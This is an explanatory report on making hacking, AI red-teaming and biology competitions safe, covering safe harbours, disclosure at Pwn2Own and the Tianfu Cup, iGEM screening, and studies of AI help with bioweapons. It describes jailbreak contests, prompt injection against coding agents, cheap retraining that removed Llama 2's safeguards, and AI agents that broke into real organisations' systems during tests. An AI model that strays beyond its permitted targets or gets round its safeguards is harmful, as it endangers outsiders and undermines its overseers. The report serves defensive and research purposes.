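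OpenAI vets the testers for its biology bounty, and Anthropic chose the firms in Project Glasswing in a similar way. Vetting keeps dangerous work within a smaller group that the company can identify. It also favours people with recognised employers and a record of similar work.

Open contests can let other people build such a record. Valen Tagliabue, who had a background in psychology, took up AI red-teaming in 2023 and won the first HackAPrompt, according to HackAPrompt. Tagliabue later became the first person to beat all eight levels of Anthropic's jailbreak challenge, winning more than $23,000. In 2023, a sponsor that considered only past security work might have turned Tagliabue away. Sponsors could avoid this by starting newcomers on harmless tasks and inviting the best of them to more sensitive ones.

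Closing accounts is a cruder form of control. A contestant trying to break a model's safeguards can look identical to an attacker in abuse-monitoring software. To help distinguish them, the policy for Anthropic's bounty programme on HackerOne requires testers to register with a HackerOne email address and label their requests with their HackerOne username. A hackathon could do the same with special accounts that expire when the event ends. Organisers should also arrange for someone at the model company to be available throughout the event, since a team locked out for one day of a two-day hackathon would lose half its time.

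These access controls don't work on a downloaded model, and even with a closed one, losing an account doesn't delete a tool the contestant has already built. The controls are therefore most useful while contestants are still building and testing, and they can't replace rules on publication.

### What a safe harbour can promise

A safe harbour addresses contestants' fear of being sued or having their accounts closed for following the organiser's instructions. A useful one names the systems contestants may attack, the methods they may use and the dates when permission starts and ends. It should also explain what to do after an accident. For example, a contestant who reaches a real customer's data might have to stop, keep no copy and report it the same day.

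LLMail-Inject's rules contained no such promise. Contestants released Microsoft from liability, while the company reserved the right to seek damages from people who undermined the contest by "cheating, hacking, creating a bot". The rules did not define hacking, although contestants had to get past a security system. Most contestants would probably have understood the word to mean attacks on the contest website rather than on that system, and Prompt Labs made that distinction explicit in its terms for HackAPrompt. Since LLMail-Inject used a simulated email service, contestants were also much less likely to harm an outsider than in a contest on real products.

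A company can give up only its own claims. Prompt Labs ran HackAPrompt on AIcrowd's platform, using models from OpenAI and others. Even if Prompt Labs had offered a safe harbour, OpenAI could still have closed a contestant's account. OpenAI was unlikely to do so because it was supporting the contest, but the terms contained no promise from OpenAI that contestants could rely on.

A sponsor cannot make promises on behalf of the police, a foreign government or a person whose data a contestant exposes. A student might also face discipline from a university that knew nothing about the event. These limits matter more in international contests, because conduct that is lawful in the organiser's country may be a crime in the contestant's. HackAPrompt has had competitors from more than 150 countries.

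Permission to test also doesn't include permission to publish. A participant in OpenAI's biology bounty may attack the model but would break the non-disclosure agreement by posting a successful prompt. The contest's safe harbour doesn't protect a stranger who downloads a published tool and uses it on someone else's system, because that system's owner never agreed to any testing.

Organisers who use several companies' models or systems should get written permission from each company and publish it with the rules. If a company refuses, the organiser can remove its product from the contest or build a simulated version for contestants to attack.

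## Practice targets, real targets and who is told of a flaw

During a contest, a contestant can attack a computer whose owner never agreed to it, or a serious flaw can reach attackers before anyone has fixed it. The most serious suspected cases of both come from China. The organisers of a 2023 contest may have had students attack a real intelligence target, and Chinese spies reportedly used an iPhone flaw from an earlier contest to target Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

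### Permission and computer-misuse law

For a contestant, the legal difference between an exercise and a crime is permission from someone entitled to give it. Organisers can give permission for their own computers, and a sponsor's safe harbour can cover the sponsor's products, but neither covers systems that belong to anyone else. A university that lets students attack its campus network may have no right to include the email or payroll systems that outside companies run for it.

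In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer to access programs or data when you know you don't have permission. The offence doesn't require damage, theft or even successful access, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison. The maximum is ten years for someone who knowingly acts without permission and either intends to disrupt a system or is reckless about doing so.

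The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also depends on permission. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not people who misuse information they had a right to see. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. This policy protects researchers less than a law would, because the department can change it and system owners can still sue.

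Neither law has an exception for students. If a student in Britain mistypes an address and scans a stranger's server, this is probably not a crime, because the student didn't know they lacked permission. Carrying on out of curiosity after noticing the mistake probably is a crime. Contestants as young as ten can be prosecuted in England, though police can choose to warn a young first offender instead.

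A written list of permitted targets therefore protects contestants who stay within it. It also makes it harder for anyone else to plead ignorance.

### Checks before play starts

A "real target" can be a real product or a real victim's computer, and organisers need to distinguish the two. At Pwn2Own, contestants attack ordinary, fully updated phones, printers and programs, but on equipment set up by the organiser. For several types of device, the attack must come from the contestant's laptop inside the contest network (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*). Most capture-the-flag contests use a cyber range, which is a closed network that imitates a real one.

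AI coding agents are harder to contain because many rely on a model running on the maker's servers. Pwn2Own requires attacks on these agents to go through something the contestant controls, such as a web page or a code repository that the agent reads. This should keep contestants away from the servers.

Organisers also need to know who is taking part. To enter the October 2026 Pwn2Own, contestants normally needed past earnings of at least $15,000 from Trend Micro's bounty programme, though the organisers could admit up to ten newcomers. Childs presents this rule as a way to make entry fair after a rush of registrations for the previous event. It also means the company has dealt with most of the contestants before.

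A student contest can't set a requirement like that, so it has to rely more on isolating its network. It should still check names and ages. Under-18s may need a parent's consent, and a secrecy agreement that a child signs may not be enforceable.

Logs help an organiser work out what happened in an accident, and they can clear a wrongly accused contestant. But they also record how people attack and defend systems. In *Capture the (red) flag* (2024), a study of Chinese contests, Cary and Benincasa found that the company Integrity Tech ran the ranges for at least 26 of the country's recurring contests. In September 2024 the FBI announced that it had seized control of a network of hijacked devices that the company ran, and connected it to a hacking group with links to the Chinese government.

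Cary and Benincasa think Integrity Tech's work on ranges probably made it better at real attacks, but they can't tell by how much. An organiser who rents a range should have a contract that specifies who can read the logs and when the provider will delete them.

Finally, someone needs the authority to stop play by disconnecting a team, or the whole network, without waiting for the judges to meet. Contestants and the owners of the target systems both need a phone number that someone will answer at any hour.

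### Contests that let AI agents loose

In 2026 several leading AI companies confirmed that their agents had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. In some cases, the companies or their partners had told the agents that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the test connected to the internet. The same thing can happen at a weekend hackathon, since it happened to companies with large security teams.

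When a contest for autonomous agents restricts manual hacking, as Tencent's did, there may also be nobody at the keyboard when an agent strays from its permitted targets. Gray Swan's requirement that a human operate each agent is safer, but it would defeat the purpose of a contest like Tencent's.

An organiser who wants agents to act with full autonomy should test the isolation before play starts. Someone should try to reach the outside world from a contestant's machine and confirm that the attempt fails. Agents usually need a connection to the company that runs their AI model, so the organiser can allow that connection and block all others. Practice targets should have private network addresses and names that nobody can register on the public internet, so that an agent that gets out is less likely to find a stranger's computer under the same name.

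The emergency stop should cut the agent's network connection, because an instruction to stop works only if the agent obeys it. Organisers should also be wary of telling an agent that everything it sees is fake, because it may then treat a real company's customer records as part of the puzzle. A student who came across those records would probably realise that something was wrong.

### The Zhujian Cup

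Northwestern Polytechnical University, a Chinese university that does defence research, held the Zhujian Cup on 30 and 31 December 2023. State media reported that 200 students from 29 universities took part. The co-hosts included companies known to supply software flaws to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency.

Cary and Benincasa found the entry forms. One was a background check that asked about political conduct, past punishments and "significant problems" in the student's immediate family. In another, students pledged not to disrupt the systems they attacked, to help delete any data they took and any backdoors (hidden ways back in) they installed, and to keep no copies. They also promised not to talk about the tasks, and accepted legal responsibility for any leak they caused that harmed the organiser or the country.

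These documents are real, and the university did describe part of the event in words that Cary and Benincasa translate as a "public network-target, actual combat attack competition". They found no range provider for the contest and no write-ups by contestants, although nearly every other contest they studied had some.

The students probably attacked a live system, though this is an inference. A practice range has no real data for contestants to take, and the organiser can wipe the machines afterwards.

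There is weaker evidence that the system belonged to a foreign organisation that hadn't agreed to the attack. Cary and Benincasa point out that New Year's Eve is a good time to attack foreign targets, since defenders may be on holiday or drunk. But it was also a weekend, when students were free. Professional testers with permission to work on live systems also promise to avoid disruption and remove their backdoors, and the pledge describes the targets as authorised. The students could have been testing a Chinese company or agency that had agreed to the test and wanted the results kept secret. Cary and Benincasa acknowledge that they have no conclusive proof.

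Their suspicion has some precedent. Intrusion Truth, an anonymous group that exposes Chinese hackers, linked a state hacking group to contests at Hainan University, which it used to find flaws and recruit students. In another case, investigators found that a contest at Southeast University shared some infrastructure with the hack of the American health insurer Anthem. These cases make it more plausible that the Zhujian Cup had a real victim, but they are not evidence about the event itself.

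Whatever happened, the pledge was a poor form of permission. The clauses that Cary and Benincasa translate describe the attack as authorised without naming anyone who authorised it, and make the student responsible if information leaks. A student who receives such a form should ask who owns the target and whether the owner has agreed in writing. If the organiser won't answer, the student should not take part.

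### Pwn2Own from demonstration to publication

When contestants find a previously unknown flaw, the organiser has to decide who to tell and in what order. Pwn2Own's procedure is the best known, and in 2026 it covered a range of AI products.

At the demonstration, teams attempt their attacks in a randomly drawn order, and each has a limited time to succeed. The organisers then announce the result, usually naming the product and the general type of flaw. For example, Childs reported that one contestant "abused an external control to exploit OpenAI Codex". The public learns from this that a weakness exists, but an attacker gets little to work with.

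Contestants hand over each attack privately with a written explanation, and the organisers check whether the flaw is new. A flaw that somebody has already reported counts as a "collision" and earns fewer points, but it can still earn money. Two teams received $20,000 each for collisions on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Paying for duplicates gives contestants a reason to hand over a flaw even if they suspect that someone has already reported it.

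Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), by a researcher who attended some of the private handovers, reports that all the contestants there had used language models, and nearly all had used them for the written explanation. Some may therefore have sent details of an unfixed flaw to an AI company before the product's maker knew about it. The researcher suggests that contestants may switch to models on their own computers to prevent leaks.

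**Notice and deadline.** Trend Micro then tells the product's maker about the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* reports that the usual 90-day limit applied to the May 2026 flaws. If the limit is counted from the last day of the contest, makers had until 14 August. The deadline for the October flaws is 6 January 2027.

Trend Micro's customers benefit during this wait. The company says it protects them about three months before everyone else by blocking attacks on flaws that the makers haven't fixed, according to TechIntelPro's *TrendAI celebrates 47 zero day discoveries at Pwn2Own 2026* (2026). It can do this without revealing the flaws to them. But it has a commercial interest in hearing about flaws first, and a sponsor with a similar interest should disclose it to contestants.

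Full details of a flaw can be published long after the 90-day deadline. In September 2026 the Zero Day Initiative (2026), the part of Trend Micro that runs Pwn2Own, published an article about a Canon printer flaw with a 2024 catalogue number. Canon and its customers had by then been given well over 90 days to deal with it.

#### The AI targets in 2026

Pwn2Own first included AI products in Berlin in 2025, when they accounted for seven of the 28 new flaws (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*). The May 2026 contest offered 13 AI targets, and contestants attempted ten. The table gives the results Trend Micro describes for nine of them.

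| Product | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | OpenAI's coding agent | Five attempts: three with new flaws, one collision, one failure |
| Claude Code | Anthropic's coding agent | Four attempts, including two collisions |
| Cursor | Coding agent | Two attempts, both successful |
| Megatron Bridge | Converts AI models between formats | Four attempts, including one collision |
| Nvidia Container Toolkit | Gives isolated programs access to Nvidia chips | Three attempts, two successful |
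| LM Studio | Runs AI models on the user's computer | Two teams found flaws; a third withdrew |
| Ollama | Runs AI models on the user's computer | One team found two flaws, one already known |
| Chroma | Database for AI applications | One team found a way to attack it remotely |
| Oracle Autonomous AI Database | Database | One attempt, which failed |

The flaws in the three coding agents had similar causes. The agents relied on ordinary developer tools that can do more than is safe for an AI agent, and they asked users to approve risks that the users couldn't judge. Contestants were therefore likely to find the same flaws, and attackers could find them too. This is a good argument for a firm deadline, because a maker that takes a year to fix a flaw can't assume the flaw will stay secret. The collision rate probably overstates the danger, though, because a contest draws many skilled people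 to the same few products in the same month.

One of the two Ollama flaws was already known, but nobody had patched it. Reporting a flaw to the software's maker is only useful if the maker acts on the report.

Contestants at the October event in Ireland found 98 new flaws and earned $1,262,000 (Gibson, 2026, *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*). That is about $12,900 per flaw, less than half the figure for Berlin. Payouts varied widely, and attacks on a single phone, Google's Pixel 10, earned $560,000 (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*).

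Antipov (2026), in *Pwn2Own за один день взломал Galaxy S26, Codex, Oracle AI Database*, reported that contestants broke Codex and Oracle's AI database, among other products, on the first day of Pwn2Own. Oracle's product had survived the only attempt on it in Berlin five months earlier. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a product is secure, and organisers should avoid advertising it as evidence of security.

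#### Entries that never reach the stage

The Berlin contest received a record number of entries, and Trend Micro had to turn some away. More contestants than expected also withdrew. The company capped the October contest at 80 entries. The contest's disclosure process doesn't automatically cover people who don't get a place, even though they may have a working attack on a product that millions of people use.

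They can still sell the flaw through Trend Micro's year-round bounty programme. A student contest is unlikely to have a similar programme, but it can give rejected teams the maker's contact details for reporting flaws and offer to help write the report.

### The Tianfu Cup

Chinese teams used to dominate Pwn2Own. In 2017 Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, argued that flaws found by Chinese experts should stay in China. No Chinese teams competed at Pwn2Own the next year, and China started the Tianfu Cup instead, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

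At the first cup, in November 2018, a contestant won a prize for using a flaw to break into an iPhone. Apple fixed the flaw in January 2019 and confirmed later that year that attackers had exploited it through websites with content related to the Uyghur community. The Conversation's *A Chinese hacking competition may have given Beijing new ways to spy* reports the allegation that the Chinese government had acquired the flaw from the contest and kept it secret to spy on Uyghurs.

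The attack and its targets are well established, but how the attackers got the flaw is less certain. The collisions at Pwn2Own show that separate teams can find the same weakness, so government hackers might have discovered this one themselves. However, there are other signs that flaws from the cup reached the state. SentinelOne's *A Walking Red Flag (With Yellow Stars)*, a description of a conference talk, states that the Ministry of State Security's branch in Jiangsu province received some. Insurance Journal describes leaked chats from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, about asking the police ministry for flaws found at the cup.

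Lawfare counts two cases in which attackers used a flaw soon after it was revealed at a contest or conference, one targeting Uyghurs and the other Hong Kong democracy groups. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, especially since spies try to avoid detection.

Apple released its fix about two months after the contest, well within the 90 days that Pwn2Own allows. A shorter deadline would probably not have prevented the attacks. If the allegation is true, the problem was that someone other than Apple was told of the flaw while iPhones were still vulnerable.

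#### China's rules on reporting flaws

China began requiring contests to disclose flaws to the government in 2018, before its better-known rules of 2021. According to Cary and Benincasa, a notice that year from the country's internet regulator and police ministry required disclosure to "public security and other relevant departments". It also repeated that hackers needed to apply to the police ministry before competing abroad.

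The 2021 rules also apply to companies. A company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to China's industry ministry within 48 hours, usually long before it has a fix. Lawfare reports that agencies with links to state security handle these reports.

On a strict reading of China's rules, a person who finds a flaw may tell only the product's maker until a fix is public. Cary and Benincasa found that some Chinese researchers report to the government anyway, out of fear. On the same reading, a Chinese contestant could not report a flaw to a foreign organiser such as Trend Micro before then, so an international contest should warn Chinese entrants to get legal advice.

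The 48-hour rule can also affect a contest with no Chinese contestants. If an organiser in London reports a flaw to a Chinese router company, the company may have to tell the Chinese government within two days. The organiser should still report the flaw, because otherwise nobody will fix it. But the organiser may want to arrange a faster fix than usual and warn the people most at risk.

#### The contest today

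The Tianfu Cup has become much more secretive. VPN Central's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy* reports that the contest returned after a two-year break on 29 and 30 January 2026, under the Ministry of Public Security. Targets included the iPhone 17, Windows 11 and Google Chrome. The organisers published no results, and the website went offline afterwards.

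The Tianfu Cup's total prizes fell to about $140,000, from $1.9 million in 2021. ThreatCluster's *China's Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Returns with Reduced Rewards* (2026) also reports lower rewards, and dates Bloomberg's report of the revival to 11 February, nearly two weeks after the event. Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether anyone broke into the iPhone, and Apple may not know either.

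### What to settle in writing

GeekCon, a Chinese-run contest that moved to Singapore in 2023, did not reply when Cary and Benincasa asked what it does with the flaws contestants find. Contestants should know this before they register, so the rules should list everyone who will learn of a flaw before it is fixed, including sponsors, the range provider and any government agency with a legal right to know. The rules should also state whether contestants may enter details of a flaw into a commercial AI model.

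Each target needs its own permission document, signed by the owner. The document should cover the same points as a safe harbour, give the system's exact addresses, and rule out methods such as overloading a server or tricking employees. If a company hosts the system for the owner, that company may need to sign too.

The rules should state when the deadline period starts, who can extend it and what happens if the maker never replies. For example, a student contest could start the 90 days when it sends the first report, allow one 30-day extension if a fix is nearly ready, and ask a national cybersecurity agency for help if the maker has not responded after two weeks. The contest also needs to name a member of staff who will still be there when the deadline arrives, because the student organisers may have graduated.

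The instructions for accidents should be short enough to remember and include the organiser's phone number. After a call, the organiser should tell the system's owner. The organiser can reasonably promise not to disqualify a team that quickly reports an honest mistake, since otherwise the team has a reason to keep quiet.

An organiser without the staff for all this can use flaws that have already been fixed, or artificial ones on a closed network. Contestants might still find a new flaw in the contest software, so even a small event needs a reporting address and someone who checks it.

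## How biology competitions check student projects

Biology contests need to do much of their checking before experiments start, because organisers can't stop an escaped microbe by disconnecting a network, as they could with a hacking agent. The best-documented example is iGEM, a student contest in synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. iGEM formed a safety committee in 2007 and set up its first formal screening process in 2011.

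iGEM began as a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2003 and became a contest with five teams the next year. By 2023 it had 397 teams and more than 8,000 participants, according to Bao, in *Engaging Scientists in Biorisk Management*. The Centre for Biosecurity (2026), a Canadian government body with a seat on iGEM's safety committee, reports more than 400 teams in 2025. They come from schools, universities and volunteer-run laboratories. Most teams plan in the spring, do their laboratory work in the summer and present it in the autumn.

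### From project choice to the final

Kuiken (2020), in *Biology Without Borders*, describes in detail the procedure as it stood in 2018 and 2019. iGEM's *Safety Rules* (2021) kept the same basic requirements. iGEM reviews its rules every year, so some details may have changed since.

The checks start when a team chooses its project. The team has to consider whom or what the work could harm, and iGEM encourages it to look for safer materials and ask whether anyone could misuse the result. Teams must also study their project's effects on society to qualify for medals, and iGEM gives a separate award for safety and security. The medals and the award give teams a reason to spend time on misuse that most hackathons don't provide.

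The team then compares its materials with the White List, which contains organisms and genetic parts that iGEM considers safe in an ordinary laboratory. Most projects use only materials on this list. iGEM more closely reviews the use of animals, parts from unusual organisms and some kinds of antimicrobial resistance. It prohibits dangerous pathogens, experiments on people and release into the environment.

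The bans on pathogens use a standard scale of four risk groups. Group 1 organisms are unlikely to make a healthy person ill, and group 4 includes some of the deadliest viruses. Under the rules Kuiken describes, teams could not use organisms from groups 3 or 4, or any genetic part from group 4. They also could not work in the two most secure types of laboratory, so a team could not justify a dangerous project by promising better containment.

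School science fairs also combine bans with conditions. The 2025–26 changes to the *International Rules for Pre-Collegiate Research* prohibit all work with prions, misfolded proteins that can cause fatal brain disease. They allow some studies of animals bred to produce similar proteins, but only in a suitable research laboratory.

A list of permitted materials has an advantage over a list of banned ones because it excludes new materials until someone asks about them. Permitted materials can still be dangerous in combination. iGEM tells teams to think about how their parts will work together, but this safeguard works only if the team recognises the danger.

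Every iGEM team files a safety form twice. In 2021 the first version was due on 25 June and the final one, signed by the academic supervisor, on 1 October, according to iGEM's *Safety Forms* (2021). iGEM encouraged students to fill in the form themselves instead of leaving it to their instructors. A team that wanted to use anything not on the White List first had to submit another form explaining where the material would come from, what the team would do with it and how it would manage the risks.

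*The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity*, an article about iGEM's experience, describes one such request from 2018. A European team wanted a genetic part from a disease-causing bacterium. The team named a different bacterium on its form than in its original enquiry, and iGEM asked why. The committee and the team's university eventually approved the work, but the committee could not establish whether the part needed an export licence, even with help from Canadian government experts. The team found another supplier because an official answer might not have arrived before the contest ended.

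Two companies do the routine screening. One uses software to look for hazardous genetic parts. At the other, certified safety professionals read every team's forms twice, first when most teams are about to start laboratory work and then when most have finished. Serious concerns go to the safety committee, whose volunteers include scientists and current and former regulators.

The software check also helps control publication, because iGEM keeps a registry of parts that anyone can use. The registry held more than 20,000 documented parts when Kuiken wrote about it. iGEM refuses dangerous parts and puts a "Red Flag" on any that might pose a risk in certain combinations. Contestants need the committee's permission to use a flagged part.

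Teams may not take anything they make out of the laboratory during the competition without permission. iGEM (2021) also required permission before a product came into contact with anyone, including team members. Teams whose projects would be useful only outdoors, such as microbes that clean up pollution, can build a prototype indoors and study what approvals a real product would need.

According to the Centre for Biosecurity, judges at the final event report possible problems to members of the safety committee, who deal with them and impose any penalties. The committee can disqualify a team immediately and readmit it if the team changes its project to comply. iGEM may also report the team to its university or school.

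iGEM lists breaches of its animal policy among the most common reasons for disqualification. The policy requires approval before any animal experiment begins, so a team can break it by doing work that the committee would have allowed.

iGEM's approval is not a guarantee of safety. iGEM's *Responsibility* (2017) warned teams that approval only gave them permission to take part, and did not certify that a project was safe or legal. Any contest with a review should make this equally clear, or students may think they can skip their university's own checks.

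### What the screening found

The earliest figures show how many teams completed safety paperwork. In 2008 iGEM began requiring teams to answer biosafety questions to be eligible for a medal. iGEM reports that 16% of teams had a safety section on their project website that year, 74% in 2009 and 100% in 2011. *Biosafety Considerations of Synthetic Biology in the International Genetically Engineered Machine (iGEM)* (Guan, Schmidt and colleagues, 2013) found that teams' safety assessments had generally improved as well, though gaps remained.

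In 2013 iGEM replaced these website statements with standard forms. About 90% of teams reported modifying an organism from risk group 1, and the other 10% used one from group 2. The sources of new or modified genetic parts varied more, with 55% of teams reporting a source in group 1, 31% in group 2, 2% in group 3 and 12% in other categories. A reviewer who looked only at the modified organism would have missed most of the teams that took parts from riskier sources.

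A part from a group 2 organism can be harmless on its own, so these figures don't show how many projects were dangerous. They also rely on what the teams reported, and they don't show how often a team filled in its form wrongly or a reviewer noticed a risk the team had missed.

The 2013 review also came late in the season. iGEM's *Safety* (2013) set a deadline of 30 August, by which time many teams had probably done most of their experiments. A review that late can keep a project out of the final but can't prevent a laboratory accident. The next year, iGEM's *Safety Hub* (2014) asked for a form about each team's laboratory by 23 June.

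### The gene drive that reviewers missed

A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to more offspring than ordinary inheritance would allow. It could spread through a whole wild population, so researchers hope to use gene drives against disease-carrying mosquitoes. Because it could spread this way, an accident in one country could also affect its neighbours.

iGEM's safety committee discussed gene drives in September 2015 and expected to have several years to write a policy. Millett, Alexanian and colleagues (2022), in *iGEM and Gene Drives*, report that it had less than one. Eleven months after scientists published a key demonstration in yeast, a team from the University of Minnesota had a gene-drive project under way. iGEM found out only when the students arrived at the 2016 final to present it.

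Several checks had failed. The team had filled in its safety form, but the professional who reviewed it did not flag the project. The students were not using a pathogen, an invasive species or anything else on iGEM's list of special concerns. iGEM also relied on universities to supervise their own teams, but Minnesota's biosafety office had no reporting rule for gene drives and did not know that the students were working on one. McNamara's 2014 thesis, *Bridging gaps in synthetic biology oversight*, had already identified universities' biosafety committees as a weak point.

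The students had planned a second genetic change to reverse the first, and had discussed the ethics of the technology. Their gene drive didn't work, and leading researchers in the field did not consider the project dangerous. iGEM still regards it as a near miss, because its checks would probably also have failed to catch a more dangerous version.

The committee drafted a policy during the final and published it in February 2017. iGEM's *Safety Policies* (2017) banned gene drives unless the committee made a special exception. To get an exception, a team must satisfy the committee that its containment is adequate and discuss its plans with outside experts, including an experienced gene-drive researcher and a current or former regulator. A team that fails to declare a gene drive can be disqualified.

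The committee defined a gene drive mainly by what it does, so that the rule would still apply if scientists found new ways to build one. This caused some confusion. Three teams declared gene-drive projects in 2017 and another three in 2018, but the committee found that none of them was working on a gene drive. iGEM clarified the definition for 2019, and by early 2022 no other team had declared one.

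Millett and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. The policy signals disapproval, sets a high standard and creates extra paperwork, and iGEM's early warnings may persuade teams to choose something else. A team may still have built one without declaring it, since iGEM acknowledges that some teams still don't know or don't follow its safety rules. The policy may also have discouraged safe and useful projects.

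iGEM is more permissive about antimicrobial resistance. Microbes that survive treatment are a serious threat to public health, but laboratories routinely use resistance genes to identify cells that have taken up new DNA. A complete ban would stop a lot of ordinary work. Millett and colleagues describe iGEM's approach as "yes, but", meaning that it allows the work with conditions, whereas its gene-drive policy is "no, but".

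#### What iGEM's organisers claim

In *Designing Safety Policies to Meet Evolving Needs* (2014), McNamara, Lightfoot and colleagues argue that stronger safety rules let iGEM accept more kinds of project. This is plausible, because a committee that can examine each proposal has less need to ban whole categories. Testing the claim would require counting the projects the committee approved, changed or refused each year. The gene-drive policy doesn't support the claim so far, since no team had used the exception by early 2022.

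Kuiken also considers iGEM's approach successful, but had been involved with the contest for nearly a decade. Two of the six people who wrote the gene-drive case study worked for iGEM. The six recommend gathering evidence on whether safety rules work, but do not estimate how many risky projects iGEM's reviewers miss.

An organiser could measure this by mixing a few invented forms with known problems into the real ones and counting how many the reviewers flag. If iGEM had tried this with a gene drive in 2015, it might have found the weakness before the Minnesota team did. The organiser would first have to decide what counts as a problem, which is difficult. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* examines how 49 students and 18 experts assessed past iGEM projects.

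iGEM's 2021 rules were written before ChatGPT appeared. They would still catch some problems involving AI, because a team needs permission to use an unlisted organism whether a person or a chatbot suggested it. An organiser adapting the rules today should also ask which AI tools a team is using, and have a qualified person check any laboratory procedure that an AI model has written or changed.

### Whether AI helps novices misuse biology

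In 2023, two events at MIT tested whether AI models could help people misuse biology. Both used models that are now badly out of date, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice et al., 2023) describes a class exercise in which students without a scientific background investigated whether chatbots could help someone cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four possible pandemic pathogens and given advice on how someone might obtain them. The exercise had no comparison group using only ordinary internet searches, so it could not show how much the chatbots added. It also didn't test whether the students could do any of the laboratory work.

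#### The 2023 hackathon

The second event was a hackathon about AI models with published weights. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who downloads them can retrain the model. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 people, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants pretended to be bioterrorists trying to obtain the virus that caused the 1918 flu pandemic.

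They put their requests to two versions of Meta's Llama 2 model. One was the standard version, and the other had been retrained to ignore its safeguards, for about $200. Gopal and colleagues spent another $20 training the second version on virology papers, but this did not noticeably improve it.

The standard version refused almost every openly malicious request. The retrained version nearly always tried to answer, and all but one of the participants found it much more helpful. In the one to three hours available, nobody obtained everything they would have needed, though one person came very close. Both versions invented facts and references, which wasted much of the participants' time. When the organisers tested the retrained version themselves, they obtained all the key information for one route in less than an hour.

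The hackathon showed that cheap retraining could remove a model's safeguards, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would help a terrorist. Participants could also search the web, and there was no comparison group using the web alone. Six of the 17 participants did not follow the instruction to make only openly malicious requests. The organisers wrote the checklist of key information and scored the results themselves. Their own faster test depended on recognising and ignoring false answers, which a beginner may be unable to do.

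Gopal and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They claimed only that AI models make such information easier to find and understand, not that it was unavailable elsewhere. They may be right, but a comparison group would have shown how much easier. They also predicted that future models would be more dangerous, which the hackathon couldn't test, and proposed making companies that publish weights liable for catastrophes.

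The researchers took some care over information hazards. They chose the 1918 virus because people today have considerable immunity to related viruses, and virologists they consulted estimated about a 95% chance that it would fail to spread. Their paper includes a diagram showing how many participants found each piece of key information, with the information blacked out. They also left out the detailed chat logs, although readers with a legitimate reason could ask for more of them.

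This let readers see the overall result without giving them a guide to obtaining the virus, but it also kept them from checking the scoring. An organiser could reduce this problem by having an independent expert examine the private material and publish an opinion. MIT's ethics board had classed the study as exempt, which gives little reassurance about misuse.

#### The trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) provide much better evidence in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They tested whether AI helped people with little laboratory experience carry out real experiments. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

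The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and half studied biology or a related subject. They attempted five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a modified type of virus used in gene therapy. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

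Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people to two groups after everyone had received four hours of training in using AI. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI models. The other 77 people could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

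| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) |

The groups differed by only one person on the main measure, so the trial gave no sign that AI helped novices complete the whole process. But so few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a large effect. The results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter of what it would otherwise have been, or raising it to 2.6 times that.

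AI did seem to help with parts of the work. The AI group grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When all participants are included, the difference in cell-growing success could be due to chance. The difference is clearer among regular attenders, but that comparison is less reliable because AI might have affected who stayed.

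Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but a modest benefit still seems more likely than none.

During the trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. These results are a reason to be cautious about the 2023 hackathon, where participants judged the models after a few hours and never had to try the advice in a laboratory.

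The models used in the trial were more than a year old by late 2026, and the best current models are considerably more capable. The trial also provides little evidence of how much AI would help an iGEM team, whose members have supervisors, teammates and months to practise. People with some training might gain more from AI than complete novices, because they would be better at spotting its mistakes.

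Few organisers could afford a trial like this. A weekend hackathon is much cheaper, but it is too small to measure a modest benefit, and its logs may contain dangerous answers. Most organisers should therefore leave this question to specialist researchers. Those who go ahead should include a group without AI, use a harmless task and decide before the event who can see the logs.

### Whether government rules reach student contests

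Government rules on dual-use biology usually apply to institutions and the research they fund or host, so whether the rules cover a contest entry can depend on where the students work. The US rules have also been changing.

A 2024 US federal policy covered research with obvious potential for misuse and experiments that might make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. Rutgers University (2025) told its researchers that the government had removed this policy on 5 May 2025 and had promised a replacement by 2 September. The replacement came more than ten months late, on 20 July 2026.

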